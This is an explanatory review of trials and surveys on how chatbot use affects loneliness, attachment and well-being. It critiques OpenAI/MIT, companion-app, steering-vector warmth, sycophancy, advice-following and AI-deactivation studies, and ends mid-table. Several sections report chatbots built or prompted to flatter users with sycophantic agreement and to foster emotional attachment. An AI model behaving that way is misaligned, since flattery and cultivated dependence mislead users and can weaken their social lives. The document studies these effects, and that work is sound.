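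OpenAI followed these users for three months. Among those active on at least 14 days, emotional cues mostly held steady or became less common, while a small group showed more of them over time. The decline could reflect how users were selected. They entered the sample on a day when they had talked to ChatGPT an exceptional amount, and if such days tend to be emotional, their later conversations would be calmer regardless of ChatGPT's effect on them. Phang and colleagues similarly note that, for users whose cues increased, they can't tell from the logs whether the chatbot or something in the person's life was responsible.

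### The four-week trial

Phang and colleagues believe users should knowingly consent to any experiment on their emotional well-being, so OpenAI and MIT recruited volunteers instead of experimenting on the platform. Each volunteer received a ChatGPT account to use for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and $100 for finishing. The researchers randomly assigned each volunteer to one of three modes and one of three types of conversation, making nine conditions.

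| | Version | What participants received |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Text | ChatGPT with Advanced Voice Mode switched off |
| | Neutral voice | A voice instructed to be more distant and professional than usual |
| | Engaging voice | A voice instructed to be livelier than usual |
| Conversation | Personal | A daily prompt such as reflecting on a treasured memory |
| | Non-personal | A daily prompt such as learning to budget |
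| | Open-ended | No prompt |

Participants could also use the account for anything else they liked, but few used it much for other things. The 981 people who finished had 31,857 conversations, about 32 each, or little more than one a day. A small number used the chatbot far more than the study required.

The researchers measured four outcomes by questionnaire. They measured loneliness with an eight-item version of the UCLA scale, and social interaction with a scale covering contact with family and friends. The questionnaire on emotional dependence was adapted from a scale of dependence on a partner, and the last one measured problematic use of ChatGPT, including preoccupation and loss of control. Participants first answered the loneliness and social interaction questionnaires at the start of the study, but didn't answer the other two until the end of the first week. The reported changes in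 dependence and problematic use therefore leave out the first week, when a new habit might well form fastest.

The researchers recruited 2,539 people, and 61% of them did not complete the study. Random assignment balances the groups at the start of a trial, but dropout can unbalance them. For example, if lonely participants dropped out of the text group because they found typing dull, but stayed in the voice group because a lively voice kept them interested, the voice group would end up lonelier than the text group even if the voice had harmed nobody. The groups that finished were similar in size, with an average of 109 people and a minimum of 99. No condition therefore lost many more people than the others, but the conditions could still have lost different kinds of people.

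### Two versions of the results

Before the trial, the eleven researchers, four of whom worked at OpenAI, registered two questions: whether the mode affected the four outcomes, and whether the type of conversation did. They have given two rather different answers.

In the first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, released in March, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported several differences between conditions. With time spent using the chatbot held constant, participants assigned either voice were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than those assigned text. However, long use of the neutral voice was associated with less social contact and more problematic use. People assigned personal conversations were lonelier but less dependent than those given no prompt. In the abstract of the revised version, Fang and colleagues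 report no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

Much of the difference may come from "controlling for how long people used the chatbot". This can create an effect where none exists, because the mode itself changed how long people chatted. In the first version, participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. A voice user who chats for six minutes a day is therefore about average for that group, while a text user who does the same is unusually keen. If lonely people tend to be keener, the text user will probably be lonelier, and the voice will look beneficial.

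As an invented example, suppose that neither mode affects loneliness, that voice makes everyone chat 1.81 minutes longer, and that people inclined to chat one minute longer are on average 0.05 SD lonelier to begin with. Among people who chatted for the same amount of time, voice users would then be 0.09 SD less lonely than text users. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text would correctly show no difference.

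The randomised study measured four outcomes. For each outcome, it compared two modes with a third and two types of conversation with a third, which makes 16 basic tests. At the 5% level, we would expect about one significant result by chance alone.

The revised result is the better estimate of the assigned conditions' effects. Given this result, large differences between the conditions are unlikely over four weeks of light use, but the trial was too small to rule out small ones.

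The trial showed how misleading the platform data could be about whether talking aloud makes people emotional. In a separate sample of 398,707 ChatGPT conversations, Phang and colleagues found that most classifiers were triggered 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice users' conversations contained more emotional cues, and the assistant's own messages triggered the classifiers more often in text. The most likely explanation is a selection effect, in which people who want an emotional conversation choose voice mode. The trial also used modified voices and paid volunteers, which could account for some of the difference between the two results.

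### Why heavy users ended up lonelier

In both accounts of the trial, people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total time spent using it. In the highest tenths, social contact fell significantly, and emotional dependence and problematic use rose significantly. People who spent more time with the chatbot were also lonelier at the end of the study.

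AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* lists this among the most significant findings of the research, directly after describing a randomised controlled trial. A reader could easily assume that the researchers had assigned some people to heavy use. They had only set a minimum of five minutes a day, and participants decided how far to exceed it. The comparison between heavy and light users is therefore a survey comparison inside a randomised trial, and at least three causal paths could produce it:

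| Path | Example | What would happen if researchers got some people to chat more |
|---|---|---|
| Use → loneliness | Evenings with ChatGPT replace evenings with friends | They would become lonelier |
| Loneliness → use | Someone who feels lonely in the second week turns to ChatGPT for company | Their loneliness would not change |
| Event → use, and event → loneliness | A broken leg leaves someone with time to chat and few visitors | Their loneliness would not change |

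Several paths may operate at once, and ChatGPT could even be comforting heavy users who would otherwise be lonelier still.

The trial provides evidence against the simplest form of selection, that heavy users were isolated to begin with. Participants who started with less social contact chatted longer, but the correlation was only −0.09, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Time spent correlated more strongly with the change in social contact, at −0.217. People who started with little contact also tended to gain some over the month, perhaps because unusually low scores tend to drift back towards the average, so starting contact can't explain why heavy users lost contact. Adjusting for it, using the correlations among all three measures, leaves the correlation between use and change in contact at about −0.22.

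The remaining possibilities are that ChatGPT use reduced contact or that something else that happened to people during the month, such as the broken leg, explains the relationship. The correlation of −0.217 is also fairly weak, with time spent accounting for less than 5% of the variation in how social contact changed.

Dropout could also produce the link. Lonely people who barely used ChatGPT may have left the study because they saw no point in continuing, while lonely people who used it a lot stayed. Heavy users would then be lonelier among those who finished, even if use and loneliness had been unrelated among those who started. Because 61% of recruits are missing from the results, this explanation can't be ruled out.

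Another trial found the opposite relationship. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked to a companion chatbot over a week, and those who sent more messages had a larger drop in loneliness. But these participants also chose how much to write, and people who felt better may have kept talking. The same objection applies to the OpenAI and MIT correlation, so the two results don't show that companion chatbots help users while ChatGPT harms them.

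### Encouraging some people to chat more

Researchers could separate these paths by letting chance influence how much people chat. They might send daily reminders to a random half of the participants and leave the other half alone. Everyone would still choose how long to chat, but the reminded half would, on average, chat longer. A coin toss doesn't make people lonely or break their legs, so if the reminded half ended up lonelier by more than chance would explain, the reminders must have been responsible. The calculation is

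effect of one extra daily minute = difference in loneliness between the halves ÷ difference in daily minutes between the halves

The comparison includes everyone in each half, whether or not they paid attention to the reminders. Dropping people who ignored them would reintroduce selection bias.

Suppose the reminders raise average use from five minutes a day to eight, and the reminded half ends up 0.03 SD lonelier. The estimated effect is then 0.01 SD per daily minute. This estimate is right only if the reminders affect loneliness solely by changing how much people chat. This assumption, called the exclusion restriction, is easy to violate. A daily message might make someone feel remembered, or irritate them, even if they never open the app. The method also assumes that the reminders don't make some people chat less, and that one participant's chatting doesn't affect another's loneliness.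 Dropout remains a problem, particularly if the reminders drive people away.

Weak encouragement also requires a large study. To detect that difference of 0.03 SD with 80% power, researchers would need about 17,400 people per group. If they could raise use by 30 minutes a day instead of three, and the effect grew in proportion, the difference would be 0.3 SD and they would need only about 174 people per group. But they would probably have to pay people for the extra half hour, and paid chatting may not have the same effect as voluntary chatting.

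Even a successful experiment would measure the effect only on people who respond to encouragement. A reminder probably wouldn't lead someone who already talks to ChatGPT for three hours a day to use it more. Heavy users, who are central to the correlation, would therefore contribute least to the estimate. To learn about them, researchers would have to encourage some of them to cut down.

The OpenAI and MIT trial unintentionally encouraged some participants to use ChatGPT more, since the engaging voice raised use by 1.81 minutes a day compared with text. This is a poor test of the effect of use, because a friendly voice could affect loneliness in other ways than by prolonging the conversation. Even if it didn't, a comparison of two modes could reliably detect only differences of about 0.22 SD or more, so each extra daily minute would have had to change loneliness by about 0.12 SD for the effect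 to be detected. At that rate, ten extra minutes a day would shift loneliness by more than a full SD, which is hardly believable. The lack of a significant difference between the modes is therefore almost no evidence about whether more use makes people lonelier.

### What the comparison group does instead

Overall, participants were less lonely at the end of the four weeks than at the start, but they also socialised less with other people. The study cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every participant had a chatbot and there was no group without one for comparison. People may have joined during a lonely spell that was about to pass, or the season may have changed how often they went out. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and would add such a group if they ran the study again. A deactivation experiment in 2026 came closer to providing this comparison by having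 some users stop.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, did include a group without a chatbot. They assigned 183 people to use a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days, and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. The chatbot group did report more desire to connect socially on days 7 and 14. This could mean that the chatbot made company more appealing, or that it left people feeling they lacked company. The result could also be due to chance, because the study measured several outcomes in several surveys.

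With about 91 people per group, the trial had 80% power only for effects of at least 0.41 SD, or about 0.30 SD if the researchers adjusted for starting scores that correlated at 0.7 with the final ones. The result is therefore evidence against a large effect of companion chatbots in three weeks, but the trial could easily have missed a diffuse harm of 0.1 SD.

Word games are also only one alternative use of the time. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews trials with other comparisons. In one six-week trial, college students assigned a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely than students who received nothing, and felt more connected to their university. In another, participants texted every day with either a companion chatbot or a randomly chosen human peer, and the chatbot reduced loneliness less. The human pairs had briefly met in person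 first, which may have given them an advantage. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, which De Freitas co-wrote, a session with a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger.

These results are compatible, because a chatbot may relieve loneliness more than watching a YouTube video but less than talking to a new acquaintance. If so, whether chatbots make a population lonelier depends largely on what they replace, and a trial that assigns the alternative can't show what users would have chosen for themselves. De Freitas, who is fairly optimistic about the benefits of AI companions, calls for rigorous research on whether they substitute for human contact.

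### Following companion users for a year

Four weeks may be too short for a chatbot to change someone's friendships. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to fictional characters and other personas, and followed up about 12 months later. By then, 439 remained in the study, and 108 of those had stopped using the app. People who used it intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and more often for companionship.

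The researchers tested whether early use predicted later well-being after accounting for well-being at the start. They found no significant direct association, but they did find a small indirect one. People who used the app intensively at first tended to keep doing so, and those who were still using it intensively had lower well-being. Through this route, a user whose initial intensity was 1 SD above average would be expected to have later well-being about 0.03 SD lower. Zhang and colleagues also found that people who used chatbots more at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and that people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. They interpret this as evidence that chatbots displace human contact.

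Adjusting for well-being at the start improves on a single survey because it accounts for differences that already existed, but it accounts for them fully only if the questionnaire is accurate. Suppose the app has no effect, and heavy users are truly 0.3 SD less happy than light users both at the start and a year later. If only 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people, the adjustment removes about 70% of the gap, and the remaining 0.09 SD looks like harm from the app. Some statistical models correct for this if researchers know how noisy the measure is.

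Even a perfect questionnaire at the start could not account for later events, such as the loss of a job. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so it is also uncertain which changed first. The figures are equally consistent with the app keeping people from their friends and with unhappy people withdrawing from their friends and then turning to the app. In addition, 63% of the original participants did not complete the second survey, and they may have fared differently from those who did.

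PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a 12-month study by Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn of 2,149 people in four English-speaking countries, 979 of whom completed all four surveys. Folk and Dunn suspect that easy but shallow conversations with AI crowd out more rewarding ones with people. More frequent surveys help because researchers can check whether someone who chats with AI more than usual in one survey is lonelier than usual in the next. Lifelong shyness can't distort that comparison, because it stays the same across surveys, but a bereavement between surveys still could.

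## Trials of relationship-seeking AI, sycophantic AI and AI advice

The OpenAI and MIT trial varied the medium and topic of people's conversations with ChatGPT, but not how warm or agreeable the chatbot was. Researchers outside the chatbot companies have since run three larger trials. One varied a chatbot's warmth, another varied its sycophancy, or readiness to agree, and in the third, researchers asked people weeks later whether they had followed the chatbot's advice. Warmth made people more attached to the chatbot. Sycophancy left them less satisfied with their social lives than a neutral chatbot did. In the advice trial, most people reported following the advice. The researchers found no lasting effect of warmth, sycophancy or advice on general well-being, but the longest trial ran for only four weeks.

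### A dial for warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made a chatbot warmer or colder by known amounts using a steering vector, which changes the model's internal workings. They chose this method because written instructions are crude and a participant can undo them by asking the chatbot to behave differently. When the researchers simulated such requests, models following written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models hardly moved.

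A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer passes long lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations to shift the model's behaviour:

steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × steering vector

Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies to find the right vector. One reply in each pair was meant to build a relationship with the user, for example by joking, professing feelings or confiding something, while the other was distant. They trained the vector so that adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. The number λ controls the model's warmth, from coldest at −1 to warmest at +1, and at 0 the model behaves as released. They used Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta lets outsiders download and modify.

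In a preliminary study, 297 people perceived the model as steadily warmer as λ rose, with little loss of coherence. Raising λ also made the model more sycophantic, with its average score on sycophancy tests rising from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. Any difference between the effects of the warm and cold versions may therefore be partly due to sycophancy.

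The trial used five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. This dose-response design, like a drug trial that tests several doses, can reveal effects that a comparison of two versions would miss. Suppose attachment averages 40 points with the coldest version, 50 with a moderately warm one and 41 with the warmest. Researchers who tested only the two extremes would find a difference of one point and might conclude that warmth hardly matters.

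Kirk and colleagues recruited a sample of 2,028 UK adults that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant talked to one version of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised the topic (personal and emotional matters, or debates about UK policy) and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between versions. In a companion study, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are weaker than comparisons within either.

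### Liking and wanting

The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones.

| Outcome | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first conversation | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| How helpful it was | no significant difference |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6 points |
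| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10 points |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14 points |
| Expecting to seek AI companionship in future | +6 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD |
| Social health | +0.04 SD, not significant |

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research between "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, and "wanting", the urge to have it again. The two usually occur together, but not always, as when a smoker craves cigarettes he no longer enjoys.

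Liking changed as expected under this account. The warm versions lost most of their advantage because people gradually tired of them and grew fonder of the cold ones. The researchers measured wanting by asking whether people felt sad that the week's conversations had finished. Wanting rose in every group, and slightly faster with warmer versions.

The six-point difference in sadness is convincing evidence that warmth increases attachment, because the researchers assigned the versions at random. The evidence that wanting grew while liking faded is weaker. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so the question no longer meant quite the same thing. The faster rise with warmer versions was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Sadness is an imperfect measure of craving too, since people are often sad at the end of something they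 simply enjoyed.

For 23% of participants, liking fell over the month while wanting rose, which Kirk and colleagues call a signal of dependency. Warm versions caused this pattern in about one extra person for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. The difference was one in 11 between people who had emotional conversations with a warm version and people who debated policy with a cold one. These figures should not be read as rates of addiction, because they depend on the direction of each person's trend, and somebody whose ratings barely moved can fall into the same category as somebody who became badly attached.

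Attachment, engagement and the expectation of seeking AI companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5. The warmest version put some people off. The researchers tested no settings between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, so the true peak could be some way above or below 0.5. They also had a language model score 100 chatbots released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model scored the equivalent of about λ = 0.28. If that conversion is right, ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to the level of warmth that creates the most attachment.

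Kirk and colleagues tried to check the questionnaires against behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, yet 44% did it. The odds were twice as high as in the single-session study, so the rate there was probably about 28%. But warm versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. A goodbye may express politeness or curiosity as well as attachment.

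The other measure of future behaviour was participants' own rating of how likely they were to seek AI companionship. After adjustment for their initial answers, those who had used a warm version rated this about six points higher. A single session had no such effect a month later. Stated intentions are weak evidence about behaviour, and the trial did not check whether participants went on to use a companion app.

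### Effects on health

The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and well-being into two scores, for emotional and social health. Warmth made no significant difference to either. This null result is more informative than most in the field because the 95% confidence interval for emotional health, −0.05 to 0.05 SD, is narrow enough to make a diffuse harm of 0.1 SD unlikely. The interval for social health was −0.02 to 0.10 SD. Over four weeks of brief daily use, a warm chatbot was therefore at most slightly worse for people than a cold one, and may have been no worse.

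People who discussed personal and emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who debated policy. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional conversations displaced something better rather than doing direct damage, because people who had them ended up about as well as people in the single-session study, while the policy debaters ended up better. That interpretation relies on comparing two studies to which people were not randomly assigned. Kirk and colleagues also report the policy debaters' advantage as 0.09 SD with a confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.25. One of these figures is probably a misprint, because the interval is so lopsided around the estimate.

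### Five studies of sycophancy

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, with 3,075 people in the United States, on whether a chatbot that constantly takes people's side changes how they see their friends and families.

| Study | People | What they did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | Rated the support they would want from an AI or from someone close | They wanted more emotional support and validation from people |
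| 2 | 391 | Discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral AI | The sycophantic AI provided more of both |
| 3 | 592 | Did the same, then imagined discussing it with a confidant | After the sycophantic AI, they expected to need more effort to be understood (0.18 SD) |
| 4 | 1,364 | Used a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks, or no study AI | Satisfaction with real social contact was lower with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one |
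| 5 | 500 | Tried all three kinds of AI and chose one | 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI |

All three chatbots used the same version of GPT-4o. A system prompt told the sycophantic one to support the user's views, and the challenging one questioned people's reasoning. Language models tend towards sycophancy, so the neutral one needed a second step that removed validating language from its replies. The neutral chatbot is a good comparison because it isolates the effect of affirmation, but it was probably less affirming than the products most people use.

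In the three-week trial, participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations, four a week, each lasting 7 to 20 turns. They chose from 16 topics, which the researchers designed around questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where a chatbot that agrees too readily could do some harm. The chatbot did not remember previous conversations. The group without a study chatbot completed only the first and last surveys.

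Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered four primary outcomes. They found no significant difference between the sycophantic and neutral groups on three of them: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above average. The fourth was how much people preferred to take personal problems to friends and family instead of the chatbot. This preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) in the sycophantic group, where people were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot as to ask friends and family.

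The result in the paper's title, lower satisfaction with real social contact, comes from a measure that the researchers had planned to collect but treated as exploratory, not as one of their main tests. Satisfaction averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD. This is about the difference we would see if one person in five had answered one point lower. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

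The true effect may well be smaller. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 341 people, and a difference between two groups had to reach roughly 0.15 SD to be significant. A true effect of 0.10 SD would therefore have been significant only if chance exaggerated it. The finding needs a replication with satisfaction as the main outcome.

Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction was lower because the chatbot came close to making participants feel as understood as the people in their lives did. Participants in the neutral group felt more understood by people than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, compared with only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. But the researchers randomised the chatbot, not how understood participants felt, so something else that affects both that feeling and satisfaction could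 explain the link. They tested one rival explanation, that the chatbot had turned people against whoever they were quarrelling with, in a separate study of 1,099 people. One conversation with the sycophantic AI did not make participants blame the other person more, although twelve conversations might.

### Does the appeal of sycophancy fade?

In the fifth study, people had a short, unlabelled conversation with each of three chatbots and chose the one they would most like to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected if they had no preference. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. OpenAI's users showed a similar preference when the company tested its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

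The two longitudinal trials had conflicting results on whether such a preference would last. Kirk and colleagues found that people felt less understood as the weeks passed, particularly by warmer versions of the chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt more understood over three weeks, with a steeper rise for the sycophantic chatbot. The trials used different models, and half of Kirk's participants were debating policy, which may explain the difference. People may also tire of a chatbot's professed feelings sooner than they tire of its agreement. If so, a company that ran a longer A/B test might find that users tired of an effusive chatbot but not of a sycophantic one.

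### Whether people act on advice

A chatbot can also cause diffuse harm by changing what people do. To study this, Kirk and colleagues had participants discuss moral dilemmas and charitable donations with the chatbot, but they are leaving those results for another paper. The main evidence on this comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also took part in Kirk's trial.

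In July 2025, researchers recruited 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, for a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Participants first chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about that topic. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions. In eight, GPT-4o discussed a personal problem, and in the ninth it discussed a hobby or interest. The eight covered every combination of minimal or detailed safety instructions, general or actionable advice, and the model having or not having personal information about the participant. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed the advice.

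| Group | Reported following the advice |
|---|---|
| All personal-problem conversations | 75.6% |
| – with personal information | 77.7% |
| – without personal information | 73.6% |
| Hobby conversations | 59.5% |

Neither the safety instructions nor the instruction to give actionable advice made a reliable difference. People also did not seem much more cautious when more was at stake. Among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% reported following the advice.

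The 75.6% who reported following GPT-4o's advice include people it persuaded, people who would have done the same without it, and perhaps some who misremember what they did. For example, a woman who has already decided to ask for a pay rise might get that advice from GPT-4o, ask for the rise, and truthfully report two weeks later that she followed the advice. These figures therefore do not show that GPT-4o changed three-quarters of people's choices.

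The hobby group does not solve this problem, because it received different advice. People may take advice about their health more seriously than advice about board games, and the hobby conversations contained less advice. To show that advice changed a choice, researchers would have to randomise the recommendation itself, as companies do with advertisements.

Suppose a chatbot advises a random half of a group of employees to ask for a pay rise, and the other half to look for a new job. Within a month, 40% of the first half ask for a rise, compared with 34% of the second. A survey of the first half would find that 40% followed the advice, but the choice of advice raised the share who asked by only six percentage points. Both suggestions could be reasonable, so nobody would need to receive bad advice. Researchers could also record people's plans before the conversation, and check what they did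 afterwards using payslips or job applications, which are more reliable than memory.

The effect of personal information comes closest to this standard. The researchers randomly assigned whether the model had this information, and the model gave about as much advice either way, so the rise of about four percentage points is an effect on what people reported doing. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 8 points. It may also overstate the model's influence. A model that knows more about someone can suggest things that already suit their plans, and such advice is easier to follow because it changes less.

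There is weak evidence that people did more than carry out existing plans. They were more likely to follow advice they had rated as surprising, which they presumably had not already intended to act on, but nobody randomised how surprising the advice was. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues that did vary the advice. People adopted an AI's moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly. This shows that a chatbot's arguments affect whether people accept its advice, although accepting moral advice in an experiment is quite different from leaving a job or a husband.

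### Whether the advice helped

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 points (roughly 0.09 SD) lower on a composite measure of well-being than people who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 points and not significant. Spending 20 minutes on a problem could lower anyone's mood, so the short-lived difference doesn't necessarily mean that the advice was bad.

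People who followed the advice had better well-being at follow-up than those who did not. The gap was at least as large for advice about hobbies, so it may not reflect a benefit of good advice. People who feel able to make changes may both follow more advice and feel better. Luettgau and colleagues also point out that some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

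In each condition, about 6 to 8% of participants moved from below to above a screening threshold for depression or anxiety between the first session and the follow-up. The rate was similar in the hobby group, so most of these changes were ordinary fluctuation. Without that comparison, they could have been mistaken for harm from taking GPT-4o's advice. But the hobby group had only about 256 people, and the trial could reliably have detected only a large increase, from about 7% to 12%.

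The participants also had more protection than ordinary users. A second model screened every reply, and the system replaced any that looked harmful before the participant saw it. Without the screening, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful message. That is about 1% of people in a single 20-minute conversation, a rate that would matter across hundreds of millions of users. The figure is rough because the experts whose judgements trained the screening model often disagreed about what counted as harmful.

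### From paid volunteers to millions of users

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that effects as small as those they found could have serious consequences across hundreds of millions of users. If 5% of people were so dissatisfied with their social lives that they were at risk of depression, and everyone's satisfaction fell by 0.20 SD, the share at risk would rise to about 7.4%, or 2.4 million more people per 100 million. This calculation assumes that ordinary chatbot use has the effect found in the trial, but the trial was not designed to measure the effect of ordinary use.

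The researchers chose the topics and paid participants to discuss doubtful personal decisions four times a week. Someone who uses a chatbot mainly to write emails gives it fewer chances to take their side against a friend. The trial may therefore overstate the average effect on users, though its estimate may be about right for people who often ask for personal advice.

A fixed schedule can also hide harm. Kirk and colleagues held the length and number of conversations roughly constant, so participants who became attached to a warm chatbot could not talk to it more. If warmth harms people mainly by making them use the chatbot more, the trial excluded most of that harm. Its reassuring result on health applies to a warm chatbot used for up to ten minutes each weekday. The schedule also kept people talking to the cold versions long enough to grow fonder of them, when they might otherwise have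 stopped after a day or two.

The benefits of talking to a chatbot may also depend on whether people chose the conversation. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a 28-day trial that assigned some people personal topics to discuss with ChatGPT and let others talk about anything. Emotional support from AI compared well only when people had chosen it, but it changed whom they wanted to talk to even when they hadn't. If this holds generally, trials with assigned topics understate the benefits of chatbots for people who seek them out, but still detect changes in whom people want to talk to.

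Recruiting people who resemble the general population also leaves few heavy users in the sample. In the survey before Kirk's trial, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. Those daily users were about 80 people, of whom roughly 32 would have received a warm version and 32 a cold one. Comparing groups that small would reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 SD or more. The trial therefore provides good evidence about typical adults but little about the people most likely to become dependent.

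Kirk and colleagues needed a model they could modify, and they describe the one they used as far smaller than the leading models. The other two trials used 2024 versions of GPT-4o, which ChatGPT no longer offers. The models' size and age matter least for results about a particular style, since a newer model can be just as warm or sycophantic. They matter more for how often people follow advice, because a more capable model may give better advice or argue for it more persuasively.

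Nearly all the outcomes were self-reported, which would bias the comparison between groups if one group exaggerated its attachment more than another. This could happen because a chatbot that talks about its feelings may lead participants to guess that the study is about attachment and answer accordingly, while one that debates policy in a flat tone gives no such hint. The goodbye task was meant to avoid this problem, and it showed no clear overall difference between warm and cold versions.

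The trials also measured many outcomes, so some significant results could be due to chance. Kirk and colleagues adjusted for this within groups of related outcomes, and their main findings on engagement and attachment remained significant by a wide margin. Ibrahim and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons within each hypothesis, which does not fully account for the number of outcomes they examined. Luettgau and colleagues argued that their Bayesian analysis needed no correction. That argument is strongest for models that pull the estimates for different conditions towards one another, which reduces extreme estimates caused by chance, but their model estimated each condition separately. Their finding on personal information, whose interval almost reached zero, is therefore weaker than it looks.

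None of the trials can show whether people would be more attached to the AI after a year or bored with it. Kirk's results contain some evidence for each, since engagement with the warm versions of the AI fell while sadness at parting from them rose.

### Two chatbots, or one and none

Like the OpenAI and MIT trial, Kirk's had no randomised group without a chatbot, so it could not detect any benefit or harm to emotional health that the warm and cold versions shared. In Ibrahim's trial, the sycophantic chatbot may have lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives, or the neutral one may have raised it. The group without a study chatbot could in principle help to show which happened, but it did not fill in the weekly surveys, and the main results compare the two chatbots. Luettgau's trial had no group without a chatbot, so its finding that advice did not improve well-being means only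 that the advice did no better than a chat about hobbies.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial in which some students received Flourish, an app designed to improve well-being, and others did not. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but faster among students with the app. Without the group that had no chatbot, the app would have seemed responsible for the whole improvement. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant benefit from a companion chatbot, so the result for an app built for well-being may not extend to companions or general-purpose chatbots.

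People in a group that receives no chatbot may still use one. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their no-AI group nothing to do between surveys, so its members could use ChatGPT as usual. Participants assigned to a cold chatbot in Kirk's trial could likewise have used a warmer one outside the trial. As chatbots become more common, researchers learn less about life without AI by withholding the study's chatbot. To study that, they have to persuade people to give up the chatbots they already use.

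## The 2026 deactivation experiment and studies of sudden product changes

In May 2026, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon began paying regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for two weeks. These users ended up slightly less lonely than a comparison group that stopped for one day, and they saw other people more. The OpenAI and MIT trial could not have detected this effect because all its participants had a chatbot.

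### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 625 people in the United States who had used ChatGPT for at least a month, used it for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Few of them used it mainly for company. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

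The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to stop using AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses belonging to AI assistants. It also checked the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, which would reveal a message sent from a phone. It could not detect someone using a different assistant on a phone, so the researchers also asked participants whether they had used any AI assistant during their assigned break.

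Zhao and colleagues had their comparison group stop use for one day instead of continuing as usual, adapting a design from an earlier deactivation study of Facebook and Instagram. They did this for two reasons. Participants who know they are getting the "real" treatment may report the improvement they think the researchers expect (a demand effect), and this is less likely if both groups have given something up. Some people also leave a study when they learn that they have to stop, so if only one group has to, the two groups no longer match. One day is short enough that it should hardly affect loneliness two weeks later.

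The table compares how much each group changed from its starting point, in SD units.

| Outcome | Two-week group minus one-day group |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 (p = 0.028) |
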